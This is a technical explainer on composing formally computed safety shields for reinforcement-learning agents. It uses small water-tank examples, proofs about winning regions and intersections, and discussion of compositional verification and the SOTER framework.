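# When Combining Separately Built Safety Shields Keeps the Whole System Safe

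## What a shield guarantees and how shields are combined

A shield is a runtime component that restricts a decision-making agent to actions from which the agent can keep meeting a stated safety requirement forever. The agent is usually a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error against a reward signal. Such a policy can perform very well on average with no guarantee that its next action is safe, so the shield adds that guarantee. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the system and a formal statement of what must never happen, and they can treat the policy as a black box.

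Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which run without end and respond to each input immediately. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Since then, the main obstacle has been scaling shields to large systems. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. By computing one shield per agent, they cut the computation time in their case studies from hours to seconds. Designers therefore often build several component shields, one for each requirement, agent or region. Each is correct alone, but they may not guarantee safety together.

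### The model and the requirement

A transition system consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a non-empty set Post(s, a) of possible next states. At each step, the agent picks an action and the environment picks a state from Post(s, a). The environment is everything outside the agent's control, such as wind, other drivers or customers, and the model treats it as an opponent. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) obtain this game from the Markov decision process, the standard probabilistic model of reinforcement learning, by removing the probabilities and letting an adversary choose among the outcomes. An outcome that occurs once in a million steps then counts as much as a common one. They concede that this may be overly conservative, but it makes the guarantee absolute as long as the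 real environment does only what the model allows.

A safety requirement is a set S of safe states that the system must never leave. Many rules take this form only when the state includes some history. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss a 100-litre hot-water tank whose inflow valve, once switched, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Water levels alone cannot express that rule, so the state must also record how recently the valve moved. The shield they compute prevents the valve from being opened above level 93, because an open valve may let in two litres a second for three seconds while nobody draws water. Limits on speed or acceleration also require history. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) shows that a shield for a limit on the k-th derivative of position must store the last k positions and needs no earlier ones.

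A much smaller tank is enough for most purposes. Its level is a whole number from 0 to 4, and levels 1 to 3 are safe. In each step, the controller pumps in 0 or 1 unit and the consumer takes out 0 or 1. The new level is the old level plus the inflow minus the outflow, kept between 0 and 4.

### Computing the winning region

A state can be safe now even though a later violation is unavoidable. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is in no danger if parked but can't avoid a crash if it is heading for the wall at high speed. Lasting safety therefore depends on staying in the winning region, the set of states from which some choice of actions satisfies the requirement forever, whatever the environment does. This region is computed by deleting the states that don't belong to it.

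1. Start with W₀ = S, all the safe states.
2. Delete from the current set Wₖ each state in which every action may lead out of Wₖ. Put differently, keep s only if some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ. The result is Wₖ₊₁.
3. Repeat until a pass deletes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region.

The procedure stops because the state set is finite and only shrinks. Koenighofer and colleagues instead start with the unsafe states and work backwards, growing the set of dangerous states, in time linear in the size of the graph. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives the same bound, linear in the number of transitions.

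For the small tank one pass is enough:

| Level | Next level without pumping | Next level with pumping | Actions that stay within 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | pump |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | both |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | do not pump |

Every safe level has at least one suitable action, so W = {1, 2, 3}. Now suppose the consumer may take up to 2 units. The first pass deletes level 1, because the tank can run dry even with the pump running. The second pass deletes level 2, which may fall to the deleted level 1 under either action, and level 3, which may fall to 1 without pumping and rise to 4 with it. No levels remain, so no shield exists.

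If the consumer again takes at most 1 but each pump command acts one step late, the state consists of a level and a pending command. No command can guarantee safety from level 1 with "off" pending or level 3 with "on" pending, although both levels are themselves safe. Safety can be guaranteed from the other four combinations, and the shield permits exactly one command in each.

### The most permissive shield

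W determines the shield. In each state s of W, the shield permits the set P\*(s) of all actions a with Post(s, a) ⊆ W. For the tank, it requires pumping at level 1, permits both actions at level 2 and forbids pumping at level 3.

P\* is a correct shield. Each state s in W remained after the last pass because some action from s leads only into W, so P\*(s) is never empty. No permitted action leaves W, which lies inside S.

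P\* is also the largest correct shield. Take any other shield P that keeps the requirement from some starting state, and let D be the set of all states the system can then reach under P. Every state in D is safe, and in each one P permits an action whose successors all lie in D. The first pass therefore deletes nothing from D, and neither does any later pass, because all of D is still present when that pass begins. So D lies inside W, and every action that P permits in D leads only into W, which means P\* permits it too. Two largest shields would each contain the other, so P\* is unique. Brorholt and colleagues describe the same object as the union of all shields for the requirement.

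A union of correct strategies is guaranteed to be correct only for safety requirements. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that liveness requirements, which demand that something eventually happens, lack a largest controller of this kind. For example, waiting any finite number of steps and then pumping satisfies the rule "run the pump at some point", but a controller that permits everything these strategies permit also permits waiting forever.

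The result also fails for probabilistic requirements. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) uses an example to prove that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and maximally permissive. In the example, the system may reach a bad state with probability at most 0.5. A coin toss leads to one of two states, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of these states meets the requirement, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to reach a bad state. The shield observes only one branch of the coin toss, so it must either block some acceptable policy or allow the unacceptable one.

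### Masking and replacing

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A masking shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent the set of permitted actions to choose from. A replacing shield, or post-posed shield, lets a permitted action through and replaces any other with a permitted one. At level 3 of the tank, a masking shield removes "pump" from that set, while a replacing shield changes "pump" to "do not pump".

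Both kinds of shield can come from the same map P\*, and Heck and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. The mask consists of the choices that the replacing shield would leave unchanged. Converting a mask into a replacing shield requires a substitute for each excluded choice, and safety does not determine which one. Corsi and colleagues use the permitted input closest to the one the agent chose, but they regard how to select the best substitute as an open problem.

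For training, the choice between masking and replacing is mostly a matter of convenience. Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as some common ones do. Replacing works with any algorithm, but Koenighofer and colleagues warn that it can slow exploration and make it harder to learn which action led to a reward, unless the learner credits the reward to the action actually executed. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the replacing shield must stay in place after training, because the final policy may still contain unsafe actions even if the learner was penalized for each unsafe proposal.

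The difference between masking and replacing shields matters more when a system has several shields. A masking shield outputs a set of safe actions, which a designer can compare with another shield's set. A replacing shield outputs a single action, which doesn't show which other actions would have been safe.

### Three wirings

The simplest way to combine shields over one shared action is to intersect their permissions, so that P(s) = P₁(s) ∩ P₂(s). For the small tank, a shield against running dry requires pumping at level 1 and permits everything at levels 2 and 3, while a shield against overflow forbids pumping at level 3 and permits everything at levels 1 and 2. Their intersection is the shield computed above. Brorholt and colleagues call two shields compatible if they share at least one permitted action in every state, and they define the intersection only for compatible shields.

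Even two shields for the same requirement can be incompatible. If one correct shield for the tank requires pumping at level 2 and another forbids it, together they permit no action there. Corsi and colleagues instead start from the most permissive component shields and prove that every non-blocking controller for the joint requirement stays within their intersection, so combining them loses no solution. The intersection may still need trimming, which means repeatedly removing states in which no action is left.

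In the second wiring, one shield controls the first agent's action, another controls the second's, and the system executes the pair (a₁, a₂). The permitted pairs form the rectangular set P₁(s) × P₂(s), which contains every combination of individually permitted actions. For each shield, the other agent is part of the environment, so the shield's guarantee depends on whether its model of the environment included that agent. Suppose two pumps feed the small tank, each with a shield whose designer ignored the other pump. At level 2 both shields permit pumping. If both pumps run and the consumer takes nothing, the level rises to 4.

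Sometimes no division of this kind works. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) study a program with inputs A and B and output R, under the rule that B must not occur at the same time as A or R. They observe that one component that corrects only inputs and another that corrects only outputs cannot enforce this rule. Whether R is acceptable depends on B, so the component that corrects outputs also needs access to B.

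The third wiring places shields in series, so that each shield's output is the proposal to the next. For masking shields this is intersection again, and the order makes no difference. Replacing shields in series can output an action that one of them forbids, even when both permit another action. Suppose a pump has speeds 0, 1 and 2, and in its current state the first shield permits 0 and 1 while the second permits 1 and 2. If the agent proposes 2, the first shield replaces it with 0, and the second replaces 0 with 2, which the first forbids. Speed 1 would have satisfied both. To fix this, the second shield must choose its substitute only from actions that the first also permits, which requires the first to pass on its whole set of permitted actions.

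*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* studies enforcers that can delay events. Each enforcer releases the longest initial part of an event sequence that satisfies its property. Running two enforcers in series does not, in general, enforce both properties when they are regular (checkable by a finite automaton), but it does if the first is a safety property. The second enforcer may shorten the sequence, and a safety property that holds for a sequence also holds for every initial part of it. Other properties may hold for the full sequence but fail for the shortened one. This approach does not work for a pump controller, which cannot postpone a step.

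### The two parts of the guarantee

A combined shield P has to satisfy two conditions from its starting state:

- **No unsafe state:** no sequence of steps that follows P leaves S.
- **No blocking:** P(s) contains at least one action in every state s that such a sequence reaches.

A shield that permits nothing satisfies the first condition from any safe starting state, because no sequence gets beyond the start. Definitions for single shields therefore usually include the second condition as well. Cano and colleagues count a strategy as winning only if it permits some action along every play it allows, and Alshiekh and colleagues require a correct shield to leave an action available. Each component shield thus meets both conditions by construction. The combination inherits them only in part, and which part depends on how the shields are connected.

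Intersection always satisfies the first condition. Both shields permit every action in P₁(s) ∩ P₂(s), so any such action keeps the system in both winning regions, and the system stays safe for as long as it has a next action. The combination can fail only by blocking. With separate actions, two non-empty sets always yield a pair, so the combination does not block while both shields remain within their winning regions, but the pair may be unsafe, as with the two pumps. Replacing shields in series are harder to diagnose because the last one always produces some action, so a conflict that would have shown up as an empty intersection becomes an unsafe command without any visible sign.

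For some software, blocking is at worst a nuisance. A security monitor can end a program that is about to break a rule, because stopping the program does no harm. Pinisetty and colleagues stress that an enforcer for a reactive system can neither halt the system nor delay an event, and must produce an output in every step. One of their test cases is a pacemaker, which could harm the patient if it stopped.

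The tank also keeps running when the shields have no permitted action in common. The consumer still draws water, and the pump must be either on or off. Leaving it off is one of the model's actions, so if the intersection is empty, at least one shield forbids leaving the pump off. If the safe band contains only level 2, for example, a shield against falling below 2 requires pumping at that level, and a shield against rising above 2 forbids pumping. Each shield is correct for its own requirement, but together they permit no action. Whether the pump is on or off, the consumer can move the level out of the band in the next step.

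Practical systems need some way to handle such states. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the requirements for a safety filter include correct optimization, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when optimization fails. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) falls back on the actions with the lowest computed risk when none meets the threshold. This keeps the agent running, but at a risk above the limit that the shield was built to enforce.

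## Two water tanks: full independence, and what happens when it is lost

The system has two copies of the small tank, each with its own pump and consumer, and each level must stay between 1 and 3. The joint state is (x, y), where x is the level of tank 1 and y is the level of tank 2, so nine joint states are safe. The simplest design gives each tank a copy of the single-tank shield, which requires pumping at level 1, permits both actions at level 2 and forbids pumping at level 3. For these two tanks, the copies together keep both levels safe from the same starting states as a shield computed for both tanks at once, and they permit the same actions.

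### The product theorem

The same holds for any two subsystems that meet three conditions:

- Separate controls: shield 1 chooses an action a₁, shield 2 chooses an action a₂, and the system can execute every pair (a₁, a₂).
- Separate requirements: a joint state (s₁, s₂) is safe exactly when s₁ lies in a set S₁ and s₂ lies in a set S₂, so the joint safe set is S₁ × S₂.
- Separate dynamics: the possible next states of subsystem 1 depend only on its own state and action and form the set Post₁(s₁, a₁). The same goes for subsystem 2 and Post₂(s₂, a₂).

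Let W₁ and W₂ be the winning regions of the two subsystems, each computed alone, and let P₁\* and P₂\* be their most permissive shields. Under the three conditions, the joint winning region is W₁ × W₂. In each state (s₁, s₂) of that region, the most permissive joint shield permits exactly the pairs in P₁\*(s₁) × P₂\*(s₂).

The proof uses the fact that, for any sets U₁ and U₂ of local states, a pair of actions is certain to lead into U₁ × U₂ exactly when Post₁(s₁, a₁) ⊆ U₁ and Post₂(s₂, a₂) ⊆ U₂. This holds because a joint state lies in U₁ × U₂ when its first entry lies in U₁ and its second in U₂. Since the dynamics are separate, Post₁(s₁, a₁) is the set of all first entries that can occur, whatever subsystem 2 does.

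Because the requirements are separate, the deletion procedure for the joint system starts from S₁ × S₂, the product of the two local starting sets. Suppose the joint set is still the product of the local sets after k passes. A joint state survives the next pass if some pair of actions is certain to keep the system in that product. By the fact above, such a pair exists exactly when subsystem 1 has a suitable a₁ and subsystem 2 has a suitable a₂, since separate controls let the system combine any two such actions. The joint state therefore survives exactly when both of its parts survive, so the joint set is again a product after k + 1 passes. When both local procedures have stopped, the joint one has too, leaving W₁ × W₂. The same fact, with U₁ = W₁ and U₂ = W₂, shows that the joint shield permits a pair exactly when each local shield permits its half.

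For the two tanks, the permitted pump settings are:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | both on | both on, or only pump 1 | only pump 1 |
| x = 2 | both on, or only pump 2 | any setting | only pump 1, or neither |
| x = 3 | only pump 2 | only pump 2, or neither | neither |

That makes 16 permitted settings out of 36. A central shield that read both gauges would permit the same 16, so letting each local shield read the other tank's gauge would add no permitted settings. Using local shields also reduces computation, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of tanks. Ten independent tanks require examining 30 safe local states instead of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 safe joint states.

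The tanks can have separate dynamics even if the two consumers do not act independently. Suppose a single consumer takes exactly one unit per step, from either tank. Each tank can still lose 0 or 1 unit, so Post₁, Post₂ and the shields do not change. At (1, 1) both pumps must run, even though only one tank can lose water in that step.

A similar theorem exists for reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a temporal specification for every sequence of inputs. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, 2021) splits a specification into two parts that may share input variables but not output variables. It also requires that a joint behaviour meets the whole specification exactly when each half meets the corresponding part. Under these conditions, a program for the whole exists if and only if a program exists for each part.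 If both programs exist, running them side by side meets the whole specification. If one part has no program, its environment has a strategy that defeats every candidate program. The environment can use the same strategy to defeat any program for the whole by ignoring the other part's outputs and picking the remaining inputs arbitrarily.

This result also covers liveness properties, which may have no most permissive shield, so it establishes only that some correct program exists. Splitting a specification can make synthesis much faster. Finkbeiner and colleagues split the specification of a buffer benchmark with three receivers, and the synthesis tool BoSy then finished in 28 seconds. Without the split, neither BoSy nor a second tool, Strix, finished within an hour. Splitting took less than 26 milliseconds on every benchmark they tried, but only 39 of the specifications could be split.

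### A limit on the total level

Suppose the two tanks stand on a platform that can carry at most 5 units of water. The tanks' controls and dynamics are still separate, but the new rule depends on both water levels. Only one of the nine joint states, (3, 3), breaks this rule.

The two local shields can now let the system reach an unsafe state even though each tank stays within its own band. At (2, 2) both shields permit pumping, and if both pumps run while nobody draws water, the next state is (3, 3). The system can also reach (3, 3) from (2, 3) if pump 1 runs and from (3, 2) if pump 2 runs.

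A joint shield for the new rule exists. The deletion procedure removes none of the eight remaining states. In those states the local shields together permit 15 settings, and the joint shield forbids three: running both pumps at (2, 2), pump 1 at (2, 3) and pump 2 at (3, 2). At (2, 2) it still permits either pump alone, so whether one pump may run depends on whether the other is running.

To keep two separate shields, the designer can replace the shared rule with stronger separate rules. If tank 1 may rise to 3 and tank 2 only to 2, the total never exceeds 5. Tank 2 must then pump at level 1 and must not pump at level 2, which is enough to keep it in its narrower band. The requirement is a product again, so the theorem applies. The separate shields are more restrictive than the joint shield, covering 6 of the 8 winning states and permitting 8 of the 12 settings it permits. Dividing the limit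 this way works only if each tank still has room to operate, since a tank confined to a single level, as in the earlier example, has no shield.

### Water that spills from one tank into the other

We now remove the platform and let the tanks' dynamics interact. Each unit pumped into tank 1 also adds one unit to tank 2, perhaps through a badly placed overflow pipe. If a and b are the amounts pumped into tanks 1 and 2, and d is the amount drawn from tank 2, then tank 2's next level is y + b + a − d.

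At (1, 3), shield 1 requires pump 1 to run and shield 2 requires pump 2 to stay off. If nobody draws from tank 2, its level rises to 4 even though both pumps have obeyed their shields. The fault is in the model behind shield 2, which leaves out the spill.

No joint shield exists for this system, because the deletion procedure removes every state. It removes (1, 3) in the first pass, (1, 2) and (2, 3) in the second, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) in the third, and the last three states in the fourth. The consumers can force a safety violation by drawing one unit from tank 1 in every step and nothing from tank 2. Tank 1 has at most two units to spare, so pump 1 can stay off for at most two steps. Each step with pump 1 on adds a unit to tank 2, until it exceeds its limit.

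### Treating the spill as a disturbance

The standard repair for coupled dynamics is to treat the neighbour's influence as part of the environment. The model of tank 2 then includes a spill of 0 or 1 unit per step, chosen by the environment, and tank 2's shield must keep the level safe in both cases. Tank 1 keeps its old model and shield.

Half of the product theorem still holds after this change. Suppose each local model includes every next state that its subsystem can reach, and perhaps some that it cannot. Then any action that a local shield permits still keeps its subsystem in its local winning region, where the shield always has another permitted action. The product of the shields is therefore safe and does not block. It may forbid some actions that a joint shield would permit, because the local models may include combinations of events that never occur.

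For tank 2, the spill and the consumer together can change the level by −1, 0 or +1. The first pass removes level 3, since the water may rise to 4 even with the pump off. The second pass removes levels 1 and 2, since the water may reach level 3 from either one. At level 1 the pump has to run, which may raise the water to 3, and at level 2 the water may rise to 3 without pumping. No levels remain, so tank 2 has no local shield.

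It gets one if the designer adds a drain that removes one unit when opened:

| Level of tank 2 | Only permitted action | Possible next levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pump | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | do nothing | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | drain | 1, 2 or 3 |

With the drain, all nine joint states are winning and the two local shields keep the system in them, but tank 2's shield leaves it no choice of action. At (3, 2), for example, pump 1 has to stay off, so no water will spill and tank 2 could safely pump. Its shield still forbids pumping because it guards against a spill in every state. Over the nine states, the two local shields permit 12 combinations of actions, compared with 20 for a joint shield.

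Brorholt and colleagues build this caution into each agent's local model, which contains every change in the agent's observations that any joint action could cause. The other agents' choices thus become part of the environment. They prove that local shields computed from such models are safe together whenever their combination exists, but warn that the result is often of little practical use because the local shields may not exist. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) report the same difficulty in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In three of their six cooperative benchmarks, no set of individual shields could satisfy the chosen safety rule against every action of the other agents. Those benchmarks have no equivalent of the drain that a designer can add to the water tanks.

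Control engineers often reduce the loss by bounding the disturbance more tightly. Nilsson and Ozay (2015), in *Synthesis of separable controlled invariant sets for modular local control design*, study linear subsystems of the form

xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Bᵢ uᵢ(t) + Eᵢ dᵢ(t).

Here xᵢ is the state of subsystem i, uᵢ is its control input, dᵢ is an outside disturbance, and the matrices Aᵢⱼ describe how the neighbours' states affect it. The aim is to find a set Xᵢ of safe states for each subsystem such that, from every state in Xᵢ, some input keeps the next state in Xᵢ for every disturbance dᵢ within its bounds and every neighbouring state xⱼ in Xⱼ. A neighbour therefore acts as a disturbance bounded by its own set. A neighbour with a smaller set disturbs the others less, so they may need less control effort.

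The sets now depend on one another. Shrinking X₁ makes subsystem 2's task easier but subsystem 1's harder, and Nilsson and Ozay note that the usual iterative methods do not readily handle this circularity. They search for all the sets at once by convex optimization, restricting themselves to linear feedback and symmetric polytopes of a chosen complexity. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed search does not prove that no suitable sets exist. They then compute, for each state, all the inputs that keep the subsystem inside its set. Local controllers can pursue any task within those inputs, which correspond to a shield's permitted actions.

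Other work follows the same pattern on larger systems. *Compositional Synthesis of Decentralized Robust Set-Invariance Controllers for Large-scale Linear Systems* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2019) computes the local sets iteratively and includes a case study with 1,000 dimensions, in which each controller reads only its own state. *Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers* (Liu and Zamani, 2021) designs local controllers against bounded disturbances and applies them to a platoon of vehicles. But for the tanks, a bound on the neighbour's state would not help, because the spill depends on whether pump 1 runs, and pump 1 must run often even while tank 1 stays within its band.

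### One pump for both tanks

The last variant has no spill, and the two levels have separate limits again. But a single pump serves both tanks and can fill only one per step, so the system can no longer execute every pair of local actions.

At (1, 1), shield 1 requires the pump to fill tank 1 and shield 2 requires it to fill tank 2. No available action satisfies both, so the combination blocks. The platform and the spill caused a different kind of failure, in which both shields had a permitted action and the result was unsafe. Some composition theorems cover only unsafe results, not blocking. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state if it takes only actions that all of its component shields permit. Each step of the proof's induction starts from such an action,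 and none exists at (1, 1).

Avoiding (1, 1) does not solve the problem. If both consumers draw a unit in every step, the tanks lose two units per step and gain at most one, so the total falls by at least one. Even from (3, 3), the total drops from 6 to at most 1 within five steps, so at least one tank is empty. Trimming therefore removes the blocked state, then its predecessors, then theirs, until none of the nine states is left.

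Each tank has a correct shield when considered alone, so examining the tanks separately does not reveal the problem. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (2016) takes a similar approach to circuits, splitting one safety problem into several smaller ones, each with a single error condition and only the variables that can influence it. Solving every smaller problem is necessary for solving the whole, but the shared pump shows why it is not sufficient.

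With a shared pump, a joint shield does exist if the consumers together draw at most one unit per step. State (1, 1) is still lost, because the pump can fill only one tank while the consumers draw from the other. From the other eight states, the two shields always share a permitted action, and the system never reaches (1, 1). That would require the total to fall to 2, which could happen only from (1, 2) or (2, 1), where the pump must run and replaces whatever the consumers take. The same limit on the consumers made no difference when each tank had its own pump.

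### Abadi and Lamport's composition principle

Computer scientists met the same problem long before shields, when they tried to derive the behaviour of a large program from the specifications of its parts. Abadi and Lamport (1990), in *Composing Specifications*, describe each component by a guarantee M that it keeps as long as its environment satisfies an assumption E. The environment of one component includes all the other components. Their composition principle infers that the whole system keeps its guarantee M under its own assumption E if:

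1. the components' guarantees together give M;
2. each component's assumption follows from E and the guarantees of the components;
3. each component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

For tank 1, the guarantee is that pump 1 takes only actions that shield 1 permits. The assumption is that only pump 1 and a draw of at most one unit change the level. Shield 1 permits actions only at levels 1 to 3, so pump 1 can be sure of keeping its guarantee only while the assumption holds. Tank 2 has a matching guarantee and assumption. When the tanks are fully independent, all the conditions are met and each assumption holds no matter what the other pump does.

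Each variant of the tanks breaks a different part of the argument. With the platform, both pumps satisfy their guarantees, but these no longer imply that the total stays at or below 5. With the spill, pump 1 satisfies its guarantee but still violates tank 2's assumption. Treating the spill as a disturbance weakens that assumption to one that pump 1 cannot violate, and the drain lets tank 2 satisfy its guarantee under the weaker assumption. The shared pump violates a requirement that appears only in the formal version of the principle, where no agent, meaning whatever carries out a change of state, may belong to two components.

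Abadi and Lamport support that requirement by showing that if two components control different agents, and each can meet its own specification whatever its environment does, then together they can meet both. The result fails when both components control the same agents. In the tank with one pump, for example, the pump can follow either shield forever but not both.

The principle also allows reasoning that looks circular, in which each component relies on the other's guarantee. Abadi and Lamport give an example with two components that send each other messages. The first promises never to send a 1 if it never receives a 2, and the second promises never to send a 2 if it never receives a 1. Together, they never send either number. Suppose each instead promises to send its number eventually if it eventually receives the other's. Then there is no guarantee that either number is sent, because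 each component can wait forever for the other to begin.

The difference arises because there is a first moment at which a safety promise is broken. Every assumption has held up to that moment, so the component that makes the forbidden move breaks its promise even though its assumptions were met. A liveness promise, which says that something will eventually happen, is not broken at any particular moment, so the formal theorem requires the assumptions to be safety properties, although the guarantees may include liveness.

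The theorem also requires each guarantee to restrict only the component's own agents. Without this requirement, a designer could try to handle the platform by having each shield guarantee that the total stays at most 5 on the assumption that it does. Any component meets that specification, so it would be absurd to conclude that the total stays at most 5, as Abadi and Lamport show with an abstract example of the same form. The total depends on both pumps, so neither shield can guarantee it alone, but each can guarantee a limit on its own tank's level, as in the division into 3 and 2 units.

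Abadi and Lamport attribute every change of state to a single agent, but here both tanks change in the same step. To apply their theorem literally, a designer would have to split the step into separate moves by the pumps and the consumers, and check the levels after all of them. The proof of the product theorem avoids this by working with simultaneous actions.

### SOTER and the requirement of disjoint outputs

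*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applies this style of composition to robot software. It is a programming framework in which each protected module contains two controllers and a switch. The advanced controller, which may be a learned policy or a third-party program, performs well but has no safety proof. The safe controller is slower but has a proof. At intervals of Δ, the switch checks whether any sequence of control outputs could make the system unsafe within the next 2Δ. If so, it hands control to the safe controller until the system reaches a set of states with enough margin. SOTER replaces the whole controller temporarily, whereas a replacing shield corrects a single action.

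Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if its timing and its safe controller meet the conditions under which this switching preserves safety. By their composition theorem, a system of well-formed modules maintains all the modules' safety invariants as long as the modules share no internal processes or outputs, though they may share inputs. In their short proof, they observe that adding a module only restricts the environment of the others, and they refer to earlier results of the same kind for the rest.

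Disjoint outputs correspond to separate controls. They rule out the shared pump but not the spill, since pump 1 and pump 2 are different outputs. The definition of a well-formed module protects a SOTER system against coupled dynamics. Desai and colleagues assume that each module operates in a completely nondeterministic context, so its safety proof must hold for anything the other modules might do. Tank 2 without a drain would fail that test before it was ever combined with tank 1. The theorem also guarantees only the conjunction of the modules' own invariants, so a limit on the combined level would have to follow from these.

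Their case study is a surveillance drone with three protected modules, which plan routes, follow them and preserve the battery. The battery's charge depends heavily on the commands of the route-following module. The battery module handles this much as tank 2 handles the spill. It subtracts the largest discharge that any control could cause in 2Δ from the current charge. If the remaining charge might not be enough to land from the greatest height the drone reaches, the safe controller takes over and lands the drone. This estimate of the discharge is deliberately pessimistic, but the designers can compute it in advance, without knowing the route.

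In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took control 109 times to avoid a possible failure, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times. In each crash, the switch had selected the safe controller, but the computer did not run it in time for the drone to recover. The composition theorem assumes that controllers run on time, but the simulation did not use a real-time operating system. Desai and colleagues expect that using one would prevent these crashes.

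When a module switches to its safe controller, it may need another module to switch too, because the first relies on a guarantee that only the other's safe controller provides. Worst-case assumptions cannot supply this guarantee, and disjoint outputs do not make the two modules switch together.

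## One machine with two requirements: shared actions and blocking

When one pump served two tanks, the two shields could require different actions from it. This conflict can arise in any machine that has several requirements but takes only one action per step. Intersecting the shields preserves every requirement as long as a permitted action remains, so the designer has to check whether one always does. If the component shields are the most permissive ones, the designer can check this by comparing them once in each state. If they conflict in some state, trimming finds the joint shield, provided one exists.

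### A conflict at one state

Corsi and colleagues illustrate the problem with seven states, a to g, and two inputs, u₁ and u₂. There are no disturbances, so each input leads to exactly one next state. Requirement 1 forbids state g and requirement 2 forbids state f. At state e, one input leads to f and the other to g. The transitions below include that fork, and the others are simple ones that make the trimming take several passes:

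| State | Next state under u₁ | Next state under u₂ | Shield 1 permits | Shield 2 permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | both | both |
| b | a | d | both | both |
| c | d | e | both | both |
| d | e | e | both | both |
| e | f | g | u₁ | u₂ |
| f | f | f | both | (unsafe) |
| g | g | g | (unsafe) | both |

The system can meet either requirement if it ignores the other. For requirement 1, it can go from e to f and stay there, so the winning region W₁ contains every state except g. For requirement 2, it can go to g instead, so W₂ contains every state except f. The two regions share the states a to e. At e, shield 1 permits only u₁ and shield 2 permits only u₂, so they have no permitted action in common and the system blocks.

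Deleting e alone is not enough, because the system may already be on a path that leads there. Trimming works backwards from the conflict:

1. The intersection permits nothing at e, so e goes.
2. Both inputs at d lead to e, so d goes too. State c loses u₂, which leads to e, but still has u₁, which leads to d.
3. With d gone, c has no input left and goes as well. State b loses u₂ but keeps u₁.
4. State a loses u₂, which leads to c, and keeps u₁. Every remaining state has an input, so the trimming stops.

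The trimmed shield permits only u₁ at a and at b, and the system alternates between these two states forever. At a, both component shields permit u₂, although this input makes a violation of one requirement unavoidable within four steps. Neither shield rules out u₂ on its own, because at e each still has an input that avoids violating its own requirement.

Corsi and colleagues trim using the ordinary procedure for computing winning regions. They add one artificial state, declare it unsafe, and redirect to it every input that the intersection forbids. Trimming should leave the winning region of this modified system. Because the program can ignore the redirected transitions, trimming takes less computation than building a joint shield from the original model, and it often needs fewer passes.

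### Why trimming loses nothing

One controller is a sub-controller of another if it is defined in no additional states and permits no additional actions. Corsi and colleagues prove that, in every transition system where the two most permissive shields P₁\* and P₂\* exist, a non-blocking controller keeps both requirements if and only if it is a sub-controller of their intersection, P₁\* ∩ P₂\*.

To prove one direction, suppose a non-blocking controller is a sub-controller of the intersection. Both shields permit every action the controller permits, so it satisfies both requirements. This half of the proof works for any two correct shields.

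The other direction requires the shields to be the most permissive ones. A non-blocking controller that keeps both requirements also keeps requirement 1. P₁\* contains every non-blocking controller for requirement 1, so it contains this controller. By the same argument, P₂\* contains it too, so the controller lies inside the intersection. If shield 1 were smaller than P₁\*, it might leave out an action that the joint controller uses, and the argument would fail.

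The most permissive joint shield is therefore the largest non-blocking sub-controller of the intersection. Trimming finds it, because an action that may lead to a blocked state cannot belong to any non-blocking sub-controller. If trimming deletes every state, the two requirements have no joint shield.

### The one-step test

A designer can check whether trimming is necessary before doing any. Let W be the joint winning region, the set of states from which some choice of actions satisfies both requirements forever. Then W = W₁ ∩ W₂ if and only if P₁\*(s) ∩ P₂\*(s) is non-empty at every state s of W₁ ∩ W₂.

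One inclusion holds in any case. A strategy that keeps both requirements keeps each of them, so W lies inside W₁ ∩ W₂.

Suppose first that the shields share an action at every state of W₁ ∩ W₂. Let s be a state in W₁ ∩ W₂, and let a be an action that both shields permit at s. Shield 1 permits a only if Post(s, a) ⊆ W₁, and shield 2 only if Post(s, a) ⊆ W₂. Every possible next state is therefore in W₁ ∩ W₂, where the shields again share an action. The system can stay in W₁ ∩ W₂ forever, and every state there is safe for both requirements, so W₁ ∩ W₂ ⊆ W.

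Conversely, suppose W = W₁ ∩ W₂, and let s be any state in this set. Since s is in the joint winning region W, some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ W. W lies inside both W₁ and W₂, so both shields permit a, and the intersection of their permitted actions at s is non-empty.

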